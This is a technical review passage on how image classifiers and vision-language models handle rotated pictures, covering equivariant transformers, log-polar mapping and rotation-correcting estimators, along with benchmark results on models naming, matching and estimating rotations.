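Recent work on photographs has used symmetry to reduce a network's computation rather than increase it. Suppose two numbers in a network, *p* and *q*, swap places when the image is mirrored. Their sum, *p* + *q*, stays the same, and their difference, *p* − *q*, changes sign. A layer that is equivariant to mirroring cannot add the difference to the sum, because mirroring the image would then change the result. It needs one weight for the sum and one for the difference, whereas an ordinary layer needs four weights to connect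 two numbers to two others. According to *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025), this roughly halves both the weights and the calculations in networks trained on ImageNet.

In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) extended the method to quarter turns, which together with mirroring give eight versions of each image. The main layers need 5.33 times fewer calculations and eight times fewer weights. The researchers made only the first half of each transformer equivariant. In the "invariant" version, the network then converted its features into ones that don't change with rotation. In the "hybrid" version, the second half was an ordinary transformer that could use the picture's orientation. The table gives ImageNet results for a large transformer with 16-pixel patches, with changes in percentage points.

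| Version | Calculations per image | Upright accuracy | Change at random quarter turns | Change at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9 billion | 84.2% | −13.4 | −13.3 |
| Invariant | 38.5 billion | 84.0% | 0.0 | −5.7 |
| Hybrid | 37.7 billion | 84.5% | −13.6 | −13.6 |

The invariant version lost no accuracy at quarter turns, although it had not been trained on rotated images. On upright images, it scored only 0.2 points below the ordinary transformer. At 45 degrees, it lost less than half as much accuracy as the ordinary transformer. Some loss is expected because its invariance isn't guaranteed at that angle, and missing corners and interpolation may add to it.

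The hybrid was the most accurate on upright photographs but as sensitive to rotation as the ordinary transformer. Half of its layers were exactly equivariant, which confirms that equivariance in early layers is not enough to keep the answer stable when an image is rotated.

Extending the symmetry to all 24 layers reduced upright accuracy to 79.5%. That version had far fewer weights, so the drop may come partly from its smaller capacity. The half-equivariant versions processed only about 14% more images per second, less than expected from their reduced number of calculations, because current graphics processors handle the smaller blocks of calculations less efficiently.

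Fu and colleagues also report better accuracy in image recognition and restoration from transformers built to handle quarter turns. They apply rotated copies of the patch embedding, then share the attention layers' weights among the copies, much as a group-equivariant CNN does. Their method also works for Swin, unlike earlier equivariant designs.

Built-in symmetry can therefore still help networks with hundreds of millions of weights. But Nordström and colleagues trained their networks only on ImageNet, and the largest vision systems learn from hundreds or thousands of times as many photographs. The study's results don't show whether the advantage would remain with that much training data.

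### Turning rotation into a shift

Log-polar mapping leaves the network as it is and changes the image. It starts from a chosen centre, called the fixation point, and describes each pixel by its direction *φ* from that point and its distance *r*. The new image has one column for each direction and one row for each value of

ρ = log₂ r

Rotating the picture by *θ* about the fixation point moves a pixel from (r cos φ, r sin φ) to (r cos(φ + θ), r sin(φ + θ)). Its distance from that point stays the same, so in the log-polar image it moves from (ρ, φ) to (ρ, φ + θ). Every pixel moves sideways by the same amount, and pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. If the log-polar image has 256 columns, each covers about 1.4 degrees, and a 30-degree rotation is a shift of about 21 columns. Enlarging the picture by a factor of *a* adds log₂ *a* to every *ρ*, which is a vertical shift. The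 mapping makes the problem easier for CNNs because they handle shifts much better than rotation.

Jérémie and colleagues retrained ResNet-101 on log-polar images 224 columns wide, in which a 30-degree rotation of the original picture becomes a shift of about 19 columns. They trained one version on whole photographs and fine-tuned another on photographs cropped to centre the object. For comparison, they retrained ordinary versions on the same pictures with a circular mask.

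| Input | Upright | Hardest single angle | Worst angle for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, whole photograph | 78.5% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Log-polar, whole photograph | 74.3% | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary, centred object | 82.5% | 68.1% | 37.4% |
| Log-polar, centred object | 77.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% |

With centred objects, the log-polar network's accuracy hardly changed with the angle, while the ordinary network's fell by 14 points at its worst angle. The mapping lowered accuracy on upright pictures by about five points, probably because it discards detail far from the centre. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the outermost circle is about 700 pixels long, but the mapping samples it only 224 times. Near the centre, it samples each pixel several times, which adds no information.

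#### A flat average with unstable answers

The log-polar network's accuracy is at least 76.4% at every angle, but its worst-case accuracy is 55.4%. Both figures are possible because different pictures can fail at different angles, as in the earlier example with three photographs. Suppose that out of 100 photographs the network always recognises 55, never recognises 15, and recognises each of the other 30 at 18 of the 24 angles. If the failures are spread evenly across the angles, it recognises an average of 22.5 of those 30 at each angle. Accuracy is then 77.5% at every angle and 55% in the worst case, close to the real figures.

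At least 22% of all the photographs were classified correctly when upright but incorrectly at some other angle. Subsampling may be part of the reason. ResNet-101's last convolutional layers keep one response for every 32 columns of input, so even with wrapping at the edges, invariance is exact only for rotations by multiples of about 51 degrees, and the test included no such rotations.

#### Dependence on the fixation point

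The log-polar mapping handles rotation about the fixation point but makes shifts much harder to handle. Suppose two parts of an object are 10 and 80 pixels directly to the right of the fixation point. If the fixation point moves down by 10 pixels, the near part is now 45 degrees above the horizontal and the far part only 7 degrees. In a log-polar image with 224 columns, the near part moves by 28 columns and the far part by about four, so the object changes shape.

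When Jérémie and colleagues moved each photograph to the worst of 121 positions, the accuracy of the log-polar network trained on centred objects fell to 10.1%, compared with 57.5% for its ordinary counterpart. The log-polar network is less sensitive to rotation but more sensitive to shifts in position, which are at least as common as rotation in everyday photographs.

A system could compensate by moving its fixation point, as people do with their eyes. In another test, the researchers tried 121 fixation points on each photograph and kept the one where the network gave the correct label the highest probability. Accuracy rose to 95.8%. But this search used the correct label, which a system wouldn't have when identifying an unknown object. The ordinary network also reached 96.2% with the same search.

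The search is more useful for finding an object whose name is already known. The best fixation point fell inside the object's bounding box in 85.1% of photographs with the log-polar network and 78.7% with the ordinary one. The log-polar network's sensitivity to position, a drawback in naming objects, helps locate them because its confidence drops quickly when the fixation point leaves the object.

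### Turning the picture upright first

Artificial mental rotation, a method from 2025, is named after one explanation of how people recognise tilted objects. A trained CNN or vision transformer processes the picture as given. A small added network uses features from several of its layers to choose one of 360 angles, one degree apart. Ordinary software then turns the picture back by that angle, and the original network classifies the result.

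Training the added network requires no new labels, because the computer rotates upright photographs and trains the network to recover the angle. The weights of the original network stay fixed, so it keeps its accuracy on upright pictures whenever the angle estimate is right.

The developers compared this with random-rotation augmentation, using nine networks on ImageNet. All the photographs had circular masks, and accuracy on rotated photographs is an average over all angles.

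| Network | Upright | Rotated, no remedy | Rotated, augmentation | Rotated, turned back first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Vision transformer | 69.1% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| Average of nine | 73.0% | 50.1% | 64.0% | 71.6% |

The advantage over augmentation was largest for the vision transformer, which needs more training data than a CNN and may not have had enough to learn every object at every angle. But augmentation might do better with longer training, since the networks that used it had to learn rotated objects as well, in the same number of training rounds as the others. The networks also trained without the other image alterations that developers normally use.

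On a collection of car photographs, rotation cut average accuracy from 86.7% to 16.5%. Augmentation raised it to 61.8%, and using an angle estimator to turn the pictures upright raised it to 79.6%. The estimator also worked for a different task without retraining. A network that labels each pixel scored 57.6 on upright pictures, 32.7 on rotated ones and 55.2 on rotated ones that the estimator had corrected.

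Software leaves faint traces when it rotates an image, and the estimator might have learned to rely on those traces instead of the image content. To check, the developers printed seven ImageNet photographs and photographed each print at 12 angles. ResNet-50 recognised 57% of the 84 pictures without the correction and 96% with it. Seven photographs are a small sample, but the correction clearly worked without the traces.

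#### When the estimate is wrong

If the estimator misjudges the angle, the classifier receives a tilted picture, even if the original was upright. Three ResNets averaged 74.6% accuracy on upright photographs without the method and 72.8% with it. Because of this loss, the method raises overall accuracy only when more than about 7% of the pictures are rotated. If 95% are upright, overall accuracy would be about 73.4% without the correction and 72.8% with it. The method might therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary holiday photographs, but it would improve accuracy greatly for a tumbling camera.

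Small errors in the estimated angle do little harm, since most networks tolerate a few degrees of tilt. The estimates were more precise for a bell, which nearly always hangs the same way up, than for a dog, which may be lying down or turning its head. An object with no usual orientation, such as a starfish seen from above, provides almost no cues for estimating how far the image has been rotated. Networks often recognise such objects at any angle, though, so rotating the image by the wrong amount may not affect recognition.

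The method also applies a single rotation to the whole picture, so it cannot correct an upside-down chair in an upright room without rotating the room too. Rotating the flat picture also cannot undo a rotation in depth. The method needs two passes through the classifier, which cut ResNet-50's speed from 474 to 233 images a second. Even so, ResNet-50 with the correction took fewer calculations than the much larger ResNet-152 trained on rotated pictures, and was more accurate on rotated pictures.

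#### Consistent is not the same as upright

An estimator can make a classifier invariant to rotation without finding the true upright position. Let *h(x)* be the estimated angle of picture *x*. If rotating the picture by *θ* always adds *θ* to the estimate, the system turns the rotated picture back by *h(x)* + *θ* and produces the same corrected picture as before. All the rotated copies then get the same label. But if the estimator consistently leaves bells on their sides, the classifier may mislabel them every time.

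Some systems therefore train the estimator and the classifier to suit each other. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes tests of this approach with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using only quarter turns. Accuracy averaged over the four orientations equalled accuracy on the original pictures, and was significantly higher than with augmentation. Choosing among four orientations is much easier than choosing among 360, so the result is little evidence of how well the approach would handle a picture tilted by 20 degrees.

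### Whether a network should ignore orientation completely

In many typefaces a 6 is exactly an upside-down 9, so a network that is invariant to half turns can't tell them apart. If both digits are equally common, such a network can identify them correctly only half the time, however well it is trained. The letters b and q pose the same problem, as do arrows on road signs.

Rotated 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart when they are handwritten. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of all digits, so a network that couldn't distinguish them would have an error rate of around 10% from those two alone. Cohen and Welling's network was designed to be invariant to quarter turns, and therefore to half turns, but its total error rate on rotated digits was 2.28%. It must usually have distinguished 6s from 9s by shape, perhaps because many people write a 9 with a straight tail and a 6 with a curved one.

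It would be convenient to build in exact invariance to small tilts only, so that a network ignored a crooked camera but still distinguished 6 from 9. This is impossible if the rule applies to every picture. If *R* is a 30-degree rotation and f(x) = f(Rx) for every picture *x*, the rule also applies to the picture that has already turned by 30 degrees, and to the next one:

f(x) = f(Rx) = f(R²x) = … = f(R⁶x)

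If a network's answer never changes when a picture is turned by 30 degrees, it also can't change after six such turns, which make a half turn, so the network must treat 6 and 9 alike. To distinguish them while still tolerating small tilts, the network's tolerance has to weaken gradually as the angle grows. A network can learn this from training pictures rotated over a limited range, but without an exact guarantee that small tilts will leave its answer unchanged.

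Orientation can also help a network recognize an object when it doesn't define the label. Nordström and colleagues' hybrid transformers were 0.3 to 0.5 points more accurate on upright photographs than their invariant ones, and the researchers suggest this is because the hybrids could use the pictures' upright orientation. Blood cells under a microscope have no right way up, so a network loses no useful information by ignoring their orientation. On a test with white blood cells, the invariant transformer beat the ordinary one on most measures. The ordinary transformer performed almost as well when the researchers rotated the cells, presumably because it had already seen cells at every angle in training.

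People's recognition is not completely invariant to rotation either, since they find it harder to tell faces apart when they are upside down. People can usually tell both what a picture shows and whether it is upside down, and some tasks require both. For example, a driver-assistance system that identified an overturned car only as a "car" would leave out the most important information.

Equivariance suits tasks that require an object's orientation better than invariance does, because it preserves the orientation. A group-equivariant network keeps it until the final pooling step, so one output could pool over the orientations to identify the object while another used them to estimate its angle. Artificial mental rotation also produces an angle, but only for the whole image, so it can't distinguish an overturned car from an upside-down camera.

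## Rotated images and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a typical design, a language model processes the output of an image encoder along with the user's question. These models train on far more images than ImageNet contains, and people can ask them for more than an object's name.

That lets researchers test four separate abilities. A model might name a tilted dog, judge whether two pictures show the same dog at different angles, estimate how far a picture has been rotated, or predict how the dog would look upside down. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For instance, features that stayed exactly the same when an image was rotated would help with naming but make it impossible to estimate the angle.

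### Naming objects and answering questions

The evidence that recent models can name rotated objects is mostly indirect. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, six models chose among seven labels, such as dog, guitar and house. All six scored 100% on photographs and between 94.5% and 97.5% on sketches. But each question showed the upright picture together with the rotated one, so a model could have named the object from the upright picture alone.

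Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested whether tilting a photograph changes a model's answer to a question about it. They rotated each image by 30 degrees in each direction and enlarged the frame so nothing was cut off. At least one of the two tilts changed the answer for 15% of images with GPT-4o, 16% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 14% and 30% with five open models. Not every change was an error, because the answers to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on the picture's orientation.

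Some of these changes may also reflect a general instability. A single tilt changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers on average, and so did a sideways shift of at most 16 pixels. For Phi-3.5-Vision, a smaller model, rotation changed 16% of answers, while shifts changed 5%.

Larger changes in orientation can do more harm. According to *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), flipping pictures top to bottom lowered scores by 10.3 percentage points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, while mirroring them left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points. A top-to-bottom flip also mirrors the picture, so the test can't show how much a half turn alone would lower scores. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) reports that strong models also got worse at spatial questions about robots when most of the camera views were upside down, although the correct answers stayed the same.

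Vision-language models are especially sensitive to rotation when images contain text. Tilting changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 26% of document images, compared with 14% of images in a more general collection. *Seeing Straight* (2025) reports that the error score of Nanonets-OCR-s, a text-reading model, rose from 2.6 on upright documents to 44.1 on rotated ones.

For the master's thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, Mithila (2026) asked Gemma-3 4B to describe nine photographs, shown one at a time at six angles. Gemma-3 correctly described an elderly man with deep wrinkles when the photograph was upright, but called him a proboscis monkey after a quarter turn and a gorilla after a half turn. Rotating another photograph changed the description from a herder with horses to a grieving man with sheep. In the other seven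 photographs, Gemma-3 described the same person at every angle, though sometimes with a different apparent gender. Mithila chose some photographs because they had already caused errors and coded the answers by hand, so the results show that serious failures happen but not how often.

The thesis also reports that fine-tuning on rotated pictures made descriptions completely consistent. That experiment used a different model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and trained it on rotated copies of four photographs. The test used the same four photographs, so the model may have memorised their descriptions.

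### Judging whether two pictures match

The main task in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* was to say whether rotating the first of two pictures could produce the second. The second was a rotated copy of either the first picture or a different one. The table gives results for rotations of 10 to 90 degrees.

| Model | Photographs, accuracy | Matching photographs accepted | Different photographs rejected | Sketches, accuracy |
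|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 99.95% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% | 89.4% | 100% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.7% | 67.5% | 100% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 14.8% | 100% | 53.4% |

The share of matching pairs that a model accepts is its true-positive rate, and the share of different pairs that it rejects is its true-negative rate. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair,

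accuracy = (true-positive rate + true-negative rate) / 2

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perfect record on different pairs mostly reflects a bias towards "no". Its results were close to those of a program that always answered "no", which would have a true-negative rate of 100%, a true-positive rate of zero and an accuracy of 50%. In another test, it answered "yes" for only 7% of pairs of identical photographs, and rotation can't have caused those errors.

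The wording of the question can change the bias. Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted only 6% of matching pairs of printed letters when asked to answer yes or no. When it chose between two full statements instead, it accepted 81% and still rejected every non-matching pair, so it could do the task. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, the same rewording mostly replaced a bias towards "no" with a bias towards "yes", raising the true-positive rate from 13% to 89% but cutting the true-negative rate from 95% to 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed by only a few points with the wording.

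The handwritten characters were hard even for the strongest models. GPT-5.2 scored 75.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9%. Nine people judged 60 pairs of characters, including Armenian and Malayalam ones, without making a mistake, and took less than three seconds per pair on average.

Photographs may be easier because a model can use names instead of comparing shapes. If one picture shows a dog and the other a guitar, naming both is enough to reject the pair. To examine this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with plain descriptions. The training included no rotated pictures or questions about rotation, and it left the image encoder unchanged. The model then accepted 81.5% of matching pairs of sketches, up from 12.7%, and still rejected all the non-matching pairs. Better naming plausibly explains the gain, although the training could also have made the model more likely to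 answer "yes" when two pictures looked alike.

Names help less with geometric figures. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the angles of such figures did not significantly affect people's performance, while Gemini's varied substantially.

### Estimating the angle

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a photograph had been rotated 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise. GPT-4o was right for 99% of upright photographs and 93% of upside-down ones, but for 69% of those rotated 90 degrees and only 19% of those rotated 270. A model would get the same scores on sideways photographs if it recognised them as sideways 88% of the time and then answered "90" in 78% of those cases, regardless of the direction of rotation. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably tell 90 degrees from 270 either.

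People averaged over 97% at every angle, partly because Niu and colleagues had discarded doubtful images that at least two of three people got wrong. Still, the photographs clearly contained enough information to find the angle, and much smaller systems, such as the estimator in artificial mental rotation, can learn to use this kind of information.

An average score can hide failures at particular orientations. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes tests with eye-chart symbols that face right, left, up or down. Every model was at least 88% accurate when the symbols faced right. Gemini's fast mode scored 11% when they faced left, 0% when they faced up and 1.4% when they faced down. Grok scored between 54% and 64% on the same three directions in fast mode, but over 95% when it reasoned before answering.

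Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested rotation in depth with a benchmark called OR-Bench. They used photographs of 73 objects on a turntable, so the exact angle between any two views was known. Each of these questions was about a pair of views:

| Question | Chance | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 50% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
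| Is the rotation small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 33.3% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1% | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

Three of the models scored above 99% at detecting rotation. The test was fairly easy because the pairs without rotation used the same photograph twice. A model only had to detect a difference between the two pictures, without identifying it as a rotation.

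People also found exact angles hard, but their mistakes were usually close, such as confusing 30 and 45 degrees. Three open models that the researchers examined in detail answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees between 91.8% and 99.6% of the time, although these were correct for only a third of the pairs. GPT-5.4 gave one of these answers 68.9% of the time. Most of the open models' answers were 90, which rounding to the nearest of the three angles can't explain, since it would turn 30 degrees into 0 and 150 into 180. The open models favoured the same three angles at least as strongly when they received no pictures, so this bias seems to come mainly from the language model.

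### Information the models don't use

A model can give a poor estimate of an angle even if its features contain useful information about it. Wang, Cai and colleagues checked this in the three open models with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read an answer from a network's internal numbers. They tested each probe on objects that it hadn't seen in training. To compare tasks with different numbers of choices, they rescaled the accuracy *a* using the chance level *q*:

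score = 100 × (a − q) / (1 − q)

A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the question with three sizes of rotation, probes that read the last internal state before the answer scored between 15.4 and 31.5, 17 to 19 points above the models' own answers. The best probe was therefore right about 54% of the time, still far below people. For exact angles, the probes and the models differed by less than two points, so fine detail about the angle was also hard to recover from the features.

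Only the probes were trained on the task, which may explain part of the difference. But probes trained on a separate collection of objects still did better than all three models, so their advantage didn't come only from quirks of the test pictures. When the researchers used a small decoder to recover the approximate size of the rotation and gave it to the model as text, accuracy on the three-way question rose by 22 to 28 points.

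Features also contain information about image-plane rotation. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, a linear probe used the features of a character and its rotated copy to identify the rotation angle from nine options. It was right 83% of the time with the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 93% with DINOv2, compared with 11% by chance. DINOv2's greater sensitivity to rotation probably made the angle easier to recover.

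Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* that the middle layers of vision transformers did better than the final ones on mental-rotation tasks. A vision-language model that receives only an encoder's final features may therefore miss some of the information in the encoder's earlier layers.

### Predicting the result of a rotation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Readable Yet Unpredictable*, 2026) showed models a picture of a short string of characters and asked what the string would be after a half turn. They used only characters that stay the same or become other readable characters when turned. For example, "b6" becomes "9q", because both characters change and their order reverses.

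Six of the nine models read both the original and rotated strings with over 93% accuracy when shown them. Given only the original, the best model predicted the rotated string correctly 6.14% of the time. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right, which made long strings harder to get right, but the test also included single characters.

Models did badly at this even when they received the string as text instead of a picture, so the failure can't be only visual. They may convert characters incorrectly or get the order wrong. The high scores on rotated strings don't show that the models can read upside-down text, because each rotated string was itself ordinary, readable text.

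The researchers also used 68 pairs of pictures that look like something else upside down. The best model predicted the new interpretation 26.5% of the time, but scored 57.4% when given the rotated picture. When choosing the rotated copy from four candidates, every model scored close to or below the 25% expected from guessing.

All nine models were small and open, so larger models may do better. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) included larger models, and scores on a mental-rotation task with a 90-degree turn ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude.

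### What carries over to CNNs

We can learn little about convolution from these results, because the vision-language models differ from ImageNet-trained CNNs in training, architecture and task, and most of their image encoders are transformers. Errors in vision-language models can also come from the language model, as with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's bias towards "no". An ordinary classifier can't make that kind of mistake, because it performs the same task on every image.

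A model's failure to estimate an angle isn't evidence that it will misname a tilted object. GPT-4o rarely detected that a photograph had been rotated by 270 degrees, but it may still have recognised what was in it. GPT-5.2's 98.9% on matching photographs isn't comparable with ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated ones, because GPT-5.2 chose between two answers and was given the upright picture, while ResNet-50 chose among 1,000 labels and was given only the rotated one. Gemini 1.5's near-human accuracy on objects in unusual poses also came from a choice between two labels.

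The failures at estimating angles show that training on a very large collection of images and text doesn't automatically teach a model how rotation works. To find out whether such training prevents errors in naming rotated objects, researchers could show a CNN and a recent vision-language model the same photographs, one at a time, upright and at the same set of angles, with the same list of labels. None of these studies made that comparison.
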